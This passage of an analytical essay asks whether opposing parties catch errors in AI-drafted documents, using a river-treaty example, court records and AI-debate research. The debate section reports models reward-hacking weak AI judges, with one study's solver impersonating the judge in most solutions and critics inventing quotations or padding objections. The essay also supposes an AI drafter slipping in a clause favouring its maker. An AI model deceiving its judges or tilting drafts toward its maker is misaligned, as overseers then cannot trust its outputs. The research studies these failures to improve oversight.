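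The countries on the river, however, differ more in what they want than in what they believe, and the model gives less reason for optimism in that case. An adviser who differs from the decision maker only in preferences doesn't expect the evidence to move the decision in his favour on average. He therefore has no motive to persuade, and the decision maker gets no clear benefit from choosing him. In the two-country example, a selfish country does gain from checking, but only because nobody there draws conclusions from its silence. The adviser with the strongest incentive is what Che and Kartik call a zealot, someone who wants a particular result and believes that the facts support it. A delegation that suspects the draft gives it less water than it is due fits that description better than one that would just like more.

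Other models show other drawbacks of opposition. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when disclosing evidence is costly, each party may disclose less if others disclose more, because it expects their evidence to bring the decision maker closer to its own view anyway. Adding a party can then leave the decision maker worse off. In Emons and Fluet (2009), *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, parties can distort evidence at a cost, and neither testifies when the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expects, so small errors may go unreported. In Fluet and Lanzi (2021), *Cross-Examination*, cross-examination makes both sides less likely to gather information, and decisions get worse.

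### When competition reduces disclosure

Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two drug companies that would both profit from more disclosure but choose to reveal nothing. Each company's drug has a 20% chance of working well for any given consumer. Half of the consumers always buy whichever drug seems more likely to work for them. The others are cautious and buy only if that chance is above 50%. Each company can either reveal nothing or let every consumer find out whether its drug would work for them. The table shows the share of all consumers who buy from each company, with company 1 listed first.

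| | Company 2 stays silent | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 stays silent | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

If both companies stay silent, the drugs look alike. The companies share the consumers who always buy, and cautious consumers buy nothing. If only company 1 reveals, it sells to the 20% of consumers for whom its drug works, and company 2 sells to everyone else who always buys. If both reveal, some cautious consumers learn that a drug suits them, and both companies sell more than if both had stayed silent. But each company does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so consumers learn nothing. If the companies colluded, both would reveal.

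The result reverses if each company can also publish facts about its competitor's drug. Company 1 then raises its sales from 25% to 40% by exposing company 2. Company 2 has the same reason to expose company 1, and consumers can learn everything. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that if each party can produce on its own any more informative result that all of them could produce together, competition never leaves the public less informed than collusion would, whatever the parties' preferences. Without this condition, competition reduces disclosure for some preferences.

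For the river draft, the condition requires that every delegation have access to the records behind every figure. If the draft exaggerates how much water an upstream country used in the past, the downstream country loses part of its allotment. But if only the upstream country has the gauge readings, the downstream country can't prove the error, and the upstream country won't disclose it.

The theorem also assumes that information costs nothing. Gentzkow and Kamenica acknowledge that if it did cost something, competition could also reduce disclosure through the public goods problem that allies face. Checking a river forecast is expensive, so this assumption matters a great deal. They also assume that the decision maker can read everything without effort and that nobody can drown out other people's information with useless messages, so the worst a party can do is say nothing. A country could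 do worse than that by having an AI system write a thousand pages of objections overnight.

### Courts in the laboratory

The economist Gordon Tullock thought that adversarial courts waste much of their effort on misleading the judge. Zywicki describes his example in *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*. If each side supplies 45% of the resources in a trial and the court supplies 10%, then 45% of the total goes toward reaching the wrong result. If the judge investigates, as in much of continental Europe, the court might supply 90% and each side 5%, so only 5% goes toward the wrong result. Tullock admitted that his belief in the greater accuracy of European courts did not rest on real data.

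Zywicki replies that somebody has to discover the facts before anyone can obscure them. An investigating judge may stop too early, and outsiders have trouble noticing. But Zywicki concedes that adversarial procedure probably costs more and that its defenders have not clearly shown that the extra accuracy is worth the expense. Countries A and B are in a similar position when they spend 20 on checks to prevent an error that would only move water between them.

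Psychologists and economists have compared adversarial and judge-led procedures in experiments. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, controlled the share of participants' evidence that favoured one side. According to Zywicki's summary of this research, lawyers with a weak case worked harder than investigators in a judge-led procedure, who tended to stop once they thought they knew enough. Adversarial procedure was especially good at uncovering hard-to-find facts but did not otherwise systematically produce more information. The side with the weak case is in roughly the same position as a delegation that the draft treats badly, so the finding supports the idea that victims search hardest, but it doesn't show that the extra facts change the decision.

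Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two co-authors published another comparison in 2000. Zywicki cites it as evidence that adversarial procedure may be preferable when the two sides' information is correlated, so that each has some idea of what the other knows. This fits the theory of the drug companies, since a party can expose its opponent only if it knows where to look. Two delegations with the same draft and the same rainfall records are well placed to expose each other.

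Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, looked at cases in which the decisive facts stayed hidden. The participants who decided these cases did not draw the conclusions that Shin's theory predicts. Under adversarial procedure, they were more inclined to split the money at stake equally. This counts against models in which a judge draws inferences from a party's silence. If the judge splits the disputed water equally, a country that hides the decisive record still gets half of it.

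### AI debate

AI researchers test adversarial procedure on a much larger scale. In *AI debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposite answers before a less knowledgeable judge. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. Debate is meant to let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, where one model argues for one answer.

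The early results depended on who could see the evidence. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but the advantage shrank when the judge could read it too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the consultants in these studies had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and that many human judges made mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Some of debate's early advantage may therefore have come from comparing it with a weak alternative.

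The human evidence has since become stronger. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total. The participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false belief about the topic. The participants then read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again.

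Among people who heard a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who heard from a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. When Carro and colleagues combined the judgments of several people, giving more weight to the confident ones, accuracy after debate reached 65.3%. These are real improvements, but random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and a judge who is still wrong in about four cases out of ten is a weak basis for a treaty.

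AI judges gained less. Without planted beliefs, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, debate made it even less likely to find the truth.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They gave AI models 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The judge was scored from 0 to 100, with equal weight given to recognising right and wrong answers. In three of five model pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy. In the other two, it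 made no difference.

The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested its claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges checked less themselves once a critic was present. In one of them, judges had verified the answer in 67% to 82% of correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% under debate. These judges summarised the objection as if it were testimony instead of testing it. An active opponent can therefore make the judge check less, an effect the economic models leave out.

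This explanation is still tentative because it rests on only five pairings. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones, so the conditions may hold more often as models improve. Elasky and colleagues found that nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and that later rebuttals changed almost no verdicts. Their critic was also free to agree with the answer, which an opposing delegation rarely is.

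*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) examines what happens when both sides learn from experience. The researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. With no opponent, the model learned to deceive the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or a critic. Its accuracy later declined while its reward kept rising.

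Kenton and colleagues then added a critic that earned whatever the solver lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver kept its accuracy. At its best, the solver was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

The critic behaved much like country B. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on persuading the judge that the solver was wrong. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fifty words, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply undid most of the damage. Rebuttals may therefore matter more when the judge can't check claims for itself and the critic has learned to bluff.

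In early trials without a length limit, the critic wrote increasingly long objections until it won almost every case, because the judge was biased toward long answers. Gentzkow and Kamenica's theorem excludes this kind of drowning out. Limits of up to 150 words solved the problem but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will produce critics that exploit the judge unless there is some restriction of this kind.

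### Arguments too tangled to settle

Even an honest and capable opponent may be unable to show a judge where an argument goes wrong. Suppose the upstream country defends the flow forecast with a chain of 100 steps about rainfall, snowmelt and evaporation, one of which is false. The downstream country is sure the conclusion is wrong, because it contradicts a long flow record, but it doesn't know which step fails. The upstream country may not know either. If the downstream country has to guess, it has a 1% chance of naming the false step. The judge will probably find nothing wrong with the step it names and decide for the upstream country. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*, and it undermines the hope behind debate that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

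In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy called prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true, rather than having to name the false one. Under certain assumptions about how stable the argument is, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. This is a mathematical result, and Elasky and colleagues did not test it in their debates.

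Some errors are harder to prove than others. If the AI system has copied three cubic kilometres where the source has five, the side harmed by the mistake can point to the number and the judge can settle the matter quickly. When a forecast rests on hundreds of modelling choices, the losing side has no such number to point to, even if it has paid for the check and has every reason to object.

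## Which errors does no opponent have reason to find?

A trial, an inspection and an AI debate all rely on someone involved who loses from an error and wants it exposed. Some errors in the river draft give none of the ten delegations that incentive. The table lists six errors an AI system could plausibly make.

| Error in the draft | Who loses | Who at the table gains by finding it |
|---|---|---|
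| A misread table cuts one country's quota | That country | That country |
| A rainfall figure is too high | All ten countries | Each of the ten, if nobody else checks |
| The minimum flow is too low for the delta | Fishers in an eleventh country, and later generations | Nobody |
| A clause ties the countries to the AI maker's own forecasting service | All ten, by a little each | Hardly anybody |
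| A drought formula fails when two tributaries run dry in the same year | One country, but nobody knows which | Nobody enough to pay for the check |
| A flattering forecast makes every country's demands fit | The people of all ten countries | No negotiator |

Opposition works well for the misread quota. The country that loses water can compare the table with its own records, and it recovers the whole loss if it can prove its case.

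Free-riding returns with the rainfall figure, and at the earlier prices there is about a 17% chance that none of the ten countries checks it. But whether a wrong figure is a common error or a one-sided one depends on how the agreement divides a shortage. If all ten take equal cuts, none of them will check once a better AI has brought the error rate down to 0.5%. If the upstream countries may fill their quotas first, the whole loss of 10,000 falls on the country at the river's mouth. At that error rate it expects to lose 50, so it checks.

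The delegations have a reason not to check the minimum flow. Any water that the draft fails to reserve for the delta goes into their own allotments, so a delegation that reported the error would be giving up water. The fishers could check the draft themselves if the ten countries published it before signing, though they would have their own free-riding problem. People who are not yet born can't check it, and they may bear all the harm if it lets countries pump groundwater faster than it refills. Outsiders are sometimes protected by luck. If the country at the river's mouth has fishers of its own, its delegation will probably read the minimum-flow clause closely.

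A clause that favours the AI's maker could be a routine-looking requirement to use a "certified" forecasting system, with criteria that match the maker's product. A competing supplier would gladly point this out but takes no part in the talks. A slight tilt in wording or emphasis is even harder to notice, because it may show up only across many documents. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compared politicians' biographies in Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia, with those in Wikipedia. It estimated, sentence by sentence, whether the author supported conservatives or liberals. Grokipedia's version was further to the right for 89% of 572 Republicans, but for only about half of the Democrats.

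Someone reading a single biography could hardly have discovered this tilt. Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent at least $100,000 got no detectable extra shift, and the test was precise enough to rule out a large one, so the tilt doesn't amount to favours for Musk's allies. A researcher with drafts from fifty rivers could make this kind of comparison, but ten delegations sharing one draft can't.

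The drought formula will hurt some country, but each delegation thinks its own chance of being the victim is too small to justify a check. Before the signing, all ten would readily agree to repair the formula, since none knows whom it will hurt, but nobody looks for the flaw. When the drought comes, the victim finds the flaw quickly, but by then another country is benefiting from it and has no reason to reopen the treaty.

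The flattering forecast differs from the honest mistake about rainfall because the negotiators' interests are no longer the same as their countries'. Suppose the ten demands add up to 60 cubic kilometres a year and the river carries 50. A forecast of 60 lets every negotiator go home with a signed agreement and everything they asked for. The shortage arrives years later, when someone else has the job. A delegation that exposed the forecast would have to tell the other nine that quotas must fall by a sixth, and it would probably lose the deal. Its negotiators may therefore prefer not to know, even if a check were free. The ten are rivals over almost everything else, but on this point they lack the opposed interests that Milgrom and Roberts's judge relies on. The opponents who might want the truth are at home, such as a finance ministry that has to pay for the dams, or an opposition party when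 the treaty reaches parliament.

### Flaws as bargaining chips

One could object that a delegation will look for any flaw, whoever it hurts, because it can use what it finds to bargain. For example, it could offer to keep quiet about the delta in exchange for a larger quota.

Suppose again that a search costs 10 and has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, and that the others would pay *S* for the finder's silence. The search is worthwhile if 0.05 · *S* exceeds 10, or *S* exceeds 200. If announcing a deal is worth 50 to each of the other nine delegations, together they could pay up to 450 to protect a flattering forecast. A finder that gets half of this, 225, has just enough reason to search.

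The motive disappears if disclosure would hurt none of the delegations. All ten would welcome a correction to an honest mistake about rainfall, so none will pay to keep it secret. The finder may still profit by telling nobody, as country A did with the overstated forecast. The threat to disclose must also be believable, and the others may doubt that a delegation that wants the deal would wreck it. The finder also has to prove that it has found an error without giving the error away. This is easy enough with the delta, because the other delegations can know about the error and still want to keep it from the fishers.

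Even when all of this holds, the other delegations give the finder a larger quota in exchange for its silence, and the fishers still lose their fishery. The prospect of a bargain can therefore lead somebody to search for an error that nobody then corrects. The error is corrected if the bargaining breaks down and the finder carries out its threat, or if somebody else can take up the complaint after the finder has dropped it.

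### When several opponents share a side

Opposing interests can also fail to expose an error with obvious victims if the loss is split among several of them. Suppose the numbers are the same as in the example of countries A and B, but one upstream country faces five downstream neighbours. The upstream country still expects to lose 25 through errors against it, so it pays 10 to check. Each downstream country expects to lose only 5, so none of them checks, although together they also expect to lose 25. The upstream country reports the errors that hurt it and keeps quiet about the others. The errors left in a draft that began with no bias then all favour the upstream country. Co-defendants run the same risk if each relies on the others' lawyers to check the opposing side's citations.

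Patents provide a real test. A patent lets its holder stop others from using an invention for a limited time, and patent offices grant some by mistake. If a firm gets a bad patent revoked, its competitors can use the invention too. The legal scholar Mark Lemley nevertheless thought patent offices could accept some "rational ignorance" and leave bad patents to litigation, according to the blog post *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004).

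Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges concluded in *Incentives to Challenge and Defend Patents* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2004) that the economics of patents often creates "a grave imbalance of incentives" between the holder and a potential challenger. Suppose a bad patent costs each of five firms 100 in royalties and a challenge costs 150. Together the firms would save 500, but no single firm will spend 150 to save 100. The holder could lose all 500, so if one firm does bring a challenge, the holder can afford to spend five times that firm's stake on the case. And if all five firms pay the same royalty, they can pass some of it on to their customers, who are not parties to the case, so part of the harm becomes an outsider error.

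*Conflict Resolution, Public Goods and Patent Thickets* (Harhoff, von Graevenitz and Wagner, 2014; final version in *Management Science*, 2016) looked for this effect in European Patent Office records. Anyone may oppose a European patent within nine months of its grant, at an estimated cost of €6,000 to €50,000, and a successful opposition takes effect in every country the patent covers. Rivals opposed 6.2% of the roughly 1.04 million patents studied.

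If free-riding matters, opposition should be more common where a few large rivals would get most of the benefit. For each patent, Harhoff and colleagues measured how concentrated the rivals' own patents were in the same field and year. An increase of one standard deviation in concentration (a typical difference between cases) was associated with an opposition rate about 8% higher, or half a percentage point. This is fairly modest support. In the raw comparison between fields, those with more concentrated ownership had less opposition, and the predicted pattern appears only after adjusting for lasting differences between fields, the year, and features of each patent and its owner. The study also measures only how often rivals objected, so it doesn't show how many of the unopposed patents were invalid.

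Crowding had a larger effect. In some fields, firms own so many overlapping patents that each can block the others' products. Harhoff and colleagues counted groups of three firms in which every pair blocked each other, and found that an increase of one standard deviation in that count was associated with 22% less opposition. The effect was stronger for owners with large patent portfolios. Harhoff and colleagues attribute it partly to fear of retaliation, since a firm that attacks a rival's weak patent risks an attack on its own. Such firms often license their patents to one another instead, which leaves the weak patents in force against everyone else.

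This counts against the idea that bargaining chips produce good checking, because firms that all hold chips have reason to leave one another alone. However, the European Patent Office may continue a case after the challenger has settled, so paying a challenger to withdraw is risky for the patent holder. Harhoff and colleagues give this as one reason most oppositions end in a decision rather than a private deal.

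Patent examination also produces lopsided errors, as in the river example. Harhoff and colleagues point out that applicants can usually get mistakes against them corrected during examination, but mistakes in their favour are more likely to survive. Patents therefore tend to be too strong or too broad.

### Whom partisans check

Supporters of rival political parties have a standing motive to find each other's errors. In 2021 Twitter (now X) started a programme called Birdwatch (now Community Notes), in which volunteers write notes on posts they think are misleading. X publishes detailed records of what these volunteers do. It displays a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree with one another agree that it is helpful.

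Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied the early programme in *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (2022). According to the review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), volunteers were more likely to judge a post negatively if it came from a political opponent, and more likely to rate an opponent's note as unhelpful. This doesn't show whether their judgments were right. MIT Sloan reports that professional fact-checkers examined 57 of the posts that volunteers had flagged as misleading, and at least one professional agreed with the volunteers in 86% of cases. Martel concluded that partisanship is a good incentive to check facts.

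The 86% is a generous estimate of *precision*, the share of a checker's flags that are real errors, because a flag counted as correct if a single professional agreed with it. It does not measure *recall*, the share of real errors that a checker flags. A group that checks only its opponents could have high precision and still miss every error on its own side.

Later studies confirm that partisanship shapes the notes. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed 213 million ratings of Community Notes and found that 71% of notes appealed to the author's own political camp, compared with 50% by chance. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) found that a fifth of the raters supplied about four fifths of all ratings. The most active raters were also the most polarised, and raters returned to notes about the same authors more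 often than chance would explain. When the researchers reran X's algorithm without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of 152,565 displayed notes disappeared.

Partisan motives explain only part of where people look for errors. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined 218,382 notes that volunteers had proposed on posts by Democrats and Republicans. About 60% concerned Republicans' posts. Among the notes that passed, which required agreement between raters from both sides, that share rose to 70%. It should have fallen if the imbalance came only from Democrats hunting for Republican errors. *@Grok Is This True?* found that both Democrats and Republicans ask AI assistants on X to verify Republicans' posts more often than Democrats' posts. Actual errors seem to attract attention too. *Request a Note* (2025) found that,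 among posts for which users had requested a note, those that an AI model rated as more misleading were more likely to get one.

Partisans can also look hard for errors and still have few of their corrections accepted. Volunteers proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts in the period that Renault and colleagues studied, and 13 passed. The other 998 were not necessarily mistaken, because a note can fail for reasons other than inaccuracy. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right. Some of these notes still divided raters on a second dimension, which the researchers interpret as trust in institutions. X had displayed only 12% of the notes that divided raters most on this dimension, compared with 72% of those that united them.

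Wack and Warren (2026) provide the best evidence on recall in *Fact-check?*. They collected 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to verify. Volunteers had written no note on 84% of them. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it called about half of the posts true and half false. Volunteers had flagged as misleading 25.4% of the posts Grok called false and 10.0% of those it called true. If Grok was right, the volunteers' recall was about 25% and their precision about 71%. For the notes that X displayed, recall was 7% and precision was about 80%.

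These figures depend on the accuracy of Grok's verdicts, and a second AI system agreed with roughly four in five of them. But recall is so low that moderate errors by Grok would not change the overall result much. Partisans are usually right when they flag a post, but they do not flag most false posts, even ones that somebody has publicly doubted.

X's rules also allow it to display only notes that call a post misleading. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming that posts in Wack and Warren's study were accurate, so X displayed none of them. A reader who sees no note can't tell whether volunteers found the post accurate or nobody checked it.

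Volunteers do check some errors that hurt both sides. Andreou and Sirivianos counted about 80,500 notes on scams and fraud, three times as many as on immigration. X displayed 27% of the scam and fraud notes, compared with 6% to 7% of those on immigration, elections and the war in Gaza. These counts are rough because keyword matching assigned only a fifth of all notes to a topic. No party gains from exposing a fake giveaway, and the volunteer's dilemma predicts that such unpaid public work will be scarce in a large group. It probably helps that a volunteer can expose such a scam in a few minutes, whereas checking the river forecast would take a team of hydrologists.

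## How well have opposing lawyers caught citations invented by AI?

A lawsuit gives people a much stronger reason to check than an argument on X does. When a lawyer cites an earlier ruling, the client on the other side may lose money because of it, and that client often pays a lawyer to read the same filing. An invented ruling is also unusually easy to detect for a lawyer with access to a legal database such as Westlaw. Judges often describe the mistake in a public ruling, which leaves a record to study.

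AI systems sometimes make up rulings, with plausible names, dates and page numbers. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis, began collecting court decisions about these "hallucinations" in April 2025. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which the court did not confirm the suspicion. It held 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026. By 23 November it held 2,334, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Many of these decisions contain only a warning.

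### Opponents who raised the alarm

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal judge in New York decided in June 2023. Lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca over an injury used ChatGPT to look for precedents because their research subscription covered few federal cases. Avianca's lawyers could not find several of the rulings and told the court. The man's lawyers stood by their citations and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had written those too. At least six of the rulings did not exist. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

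Opponents have since caught much larger firms. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell admitted to a New York bankruptcy court that an emergency motion contained false citations, after lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, on the other side, had pointed them out. The firm then reviewed its work and reported errors in other documents it had filed. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, describes this case and several others in which finding the errors paid off:

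- In *Williams v. Honl*, an Oregon appeal, the court ordered the lawyers who had filed the invented material to pay their opponents just over $8,000.
- In *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners*, an Arizona employment case, the defendant found invented citations in the complaint and in later filings. The plaintiff's lawyers blamed a law clerk, among other excuses, and the court made them and their firms pay for the time the defendant had spent on the problem.
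- In *Support Community v. MPH International*, a California case, the court let the defendant refile its motion without the invented cases but did not let it put real ones in their place.

An Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay a combined $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Awards like these mostly repay the finder for work already done. But as the California case shows, finding fake citations can also weaken the other side's argument. The theory of one-sided errors relies on this kind of private reward.

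Filers did not always stop after being caught. *Beyond the Mirage*, a New York State Bar Association article, describes a foreclosure appeal in which the lender's lawyer detected six invented cases in the borrower's brief. The borrower's side responded with papers citing more invented cases.

A co-defendant's lawyer may also catch false citations. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York federal case, one defendant's lawyer noticed false citations in a co-defendant's motion, asked the co-defendant's lawyer to correct them, and told the judge when nothing happened. The co-defendant's lawyer then filed more AI-generated material and gave the judge answers that were mostly untrue. In February 2026, the co-defendant lost the case by default. The lawyer who reported the citations could be an example of an ally who checks, but co-defendants are not simply allies, because they often have reason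 to blame each other.

### Opponents who noticed nothing

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, which a California appeals court decided in September 2025, 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in the plaintiff's opening brief were fabricated, and no one caught them before the judges did. The plaintiff's lawyer had drafted the appeal briefs, asked ChatGPT to improve them, and checked them for errors with Claude, Gemini and Grok. He filed them without reading the final version. Mixon (2025), a managing attorney at the same court, writes in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that the four systems reinforced one another's inventions instead of catching them.

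The opposing lawyers answered the brief as if its authorities were real. They seem to have learned of the problem only when the court ordered the plaintiff's lawyer to explain himself. He had to pay the court a $10,000 fine. According to the legal news site LawNext, the court refused the opposing side's request for legal fees because that side had neither reported the fakes nor, apparently, noticed them. The court also said that citing so much invented law would have justified dismissing the appeal, so the opponents missed a chance to end the case early.

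The dispute between Joan Pablo Torres Campos and Leslie Ann Munoz, which another California appeals court decided in March 2026, is the clearest counterexample to the idea that victims find the errors that hurt them. Torres Campos wanted shared custody of the couple's dog. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* gives the sequence:

1. Munoz's lawyer refused the request in a letter that cited two invented cases.
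2. Torres Campos's lawyer replied to the letter without questioning them.
3. Torres Campos's lawyer then drafted a proposed order for the judge that cited both cases as real.
4. The trial judge adopted the order.

Torres Campos appealed, arguing that the judge had relied on cases that did not exist. Two lawyers and the judge had handled the citations. The appeals court agreed that relying on them was an error but held that he had lost the right to complain, because his own lawyer had put the cases in the proposed order. A river delegation would make the same mistake as his lawyer if it copied a rival's false precedent into its own counterproposal.

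In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota case from November 2025, the judge discovered the invented cases only after the hearing, when looking up each side's main authorities to read them. The opposing lawyer admitted that he had not reviewed the cases his opponent cited. *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026), a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes that ruling. It also quotes two similar rulings against plaintiffs' lawyers, *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* in Texas and *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District* in Mississippi, in which the judges remarked that the defendant could have pointed out the fakes.

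Federal appeals judges in Chicago have twice questioned opposing lawyers' failure to catch citation errors. In *Dec v. Mullin* (March 2026), they wrote that this failure "gives us pause". In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche* (June 2026), about half the cases in a brief either did not exist or were falsely labeled as the Chicago court's decisions. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* reports that the judges asked the government's lawyer at the hearing whether the government should have noticed.

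Some failures also look like free-riding among opponents. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, a woman who tripped on a loose brick sued both the city and the owner of the property next to the sidewalk. While preparing for the appeal hearing, the judges found that her lawyer's brief cited at least three cases that appear to be fictitious and misstated the law in ten others. The owner's lawyer said he had not noticed. The city's lawyer said she had read all the briefs but hadn't focused on that part because "it was not our issue". Neither lawyer checked the citations that mainly concerned the other defendant or that seemed to state only general principles.

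In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a New York federal case that Barago also describes, the plaintiff filed separate responses to two sets of defendants, both citing numerous invented cases. Two defendants pointed this out in a joint reply, and the judge ordered the plaintiff's lawyer to explain. Only after that order did a third defendant ask for sanctions and its own legal fees. The judge refused in April 2026, noting that this defendant's earlier reply had not mentioned the fakes. Two careful defendants were enough to expose the error for all three, as the volunteer's dilemma predicts.

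Sometimes neither side is in a good position to complain about the other's AI errors. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (June 2026), a dispute over a lawyer's fees, a federal judge in Mississippi found AI errors in both parties' briefs and removed all four lawyers from the case, according to Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs*. A lawyer who has filed unchecked AI text has reason not to start a search for invented citations, because the other side might search that lawyer's filings in return. Harhoff and colleagues suspected a similar fear of retaliation among patent holders.

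### What an opponent gains by looking

These failures are less surprising if an invented citation often does little harm to the opponent's case. Suppose a dispute is worth $100,000, checking every citation in a brief costs $500, and there is a 2% chance that one is invented. If exposing a fake would turn a certain loss into a certain win, the check is worth $2,000 on average. But if it would only raise the opponent's chance of winning from 90% to 95%, the check is worth $100, and a lawyer who cares only about this client's money won't do it.

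The Volokh Conspiracy post's author at first thought lawyers had no reason to check every citation, because many support minor points that nobody disputes. Software can scan a brief quickly, but a lawyer still has to examine each warning, rule out typing errors and write up the result at the client's expense. ICLR's *The Curious Case of the Cases That Were Not* notes that the judge in *Mata* counted the opponent's wasted time and money among the harms of fake authorities.

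This explanation fits *Noland*, where the court found the appeal frivolous, and *Landberg*, where both defendants won although neither had noticed the fakes. It doesn't fit the dog-custody case, where Torres Campos lost his strongest argument on appeal because of the mistake. Habit probably matters there. LawNext notes that before generative AI, lawyers could fairly safely assume that a case their opponent cited existed, even if it didn't support the point. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that lawyers might in the past have double-checked only citations that looked questionable. Citations invented by AI look normal, so a lawyer who still checks this way will miss them.

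The opponents who missed the errors were often public bodies, including the cities of New York and Laredo, the Mississippi school district, and the federal government in *Perez-Castillo*. This may only reflect how often public bodies are sued. But their lawyers may also have many cases and little personal stake in any one of them, which would weaken the incentive that adversarial procedure depends on.

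Invented cases also harm people outside the lawsuit. Once a judge adopts a false precedent, other lawyers may cite it and other judges may follow it, as the judge in *Nuvola* warned. So an invented case that supports an undisputed rule may be an outsider error, even in a dispute between two opponents.

### Who finds the errors

There seems to be no published count of who discovered the errors in these cases. Bloomberg Government reports that opposing lawyers often find them and judges sometimes do, but gives no figures. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) analyses 114 American cases from Charlotin's database in which the opponent, the court or both identified errors in a lawyer's filing, but it doesn't separate the errors opponents found from those courts found.

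In the database, plaintiffs' lawyers filed the errors in 56% of the cases, and defendants' lawyers in 31%. Half of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Small firms and plaintiffs' lawyers may make more of these mistakes, but their opponents may also check more carefully. The database can't separate these explanations.

The database also has no field for who found the invented citations. A copy from January 2026 includes 50 decisions dated between 9 and 23 January. Charlotin describes what the court said or did in a few of the notes on these decisions, but never mentions an opponent pointing out the invented citations. Finding out who caught them would require searching the court files behind each entry.

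An opponent exposed the errors in nine of the cases described above, counting the Illinois firm and one more case described below. In seven, the court apparently found them after the opponent had missed them. These cases come largely from articles that lawyers and journalists wrote to illustrate either diligence or negligence, so the proportion doesn't show how well opposing lawyers catch invented citations in general.

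### What the record leaves out

We could not work out what share of errors opponents catch even from a complete count of who found the errors. Suppose 1,000 filings contain an invented case. In the first column of the table, opponents catch 20% and judges catch 5% of the rest. In the second, opponents catch 80% and judges catch 80% of the rest.

| | Opponents rarely catch fakes | Opponents usually catch fakes |
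|---|---|---|
| Found by an opponent | 200 | 800 |
| Found by a judge | 40 | 160 |
| Found by nobody | 760 | 40 |
| Opponents' share of the known errors | 83% | 83% |

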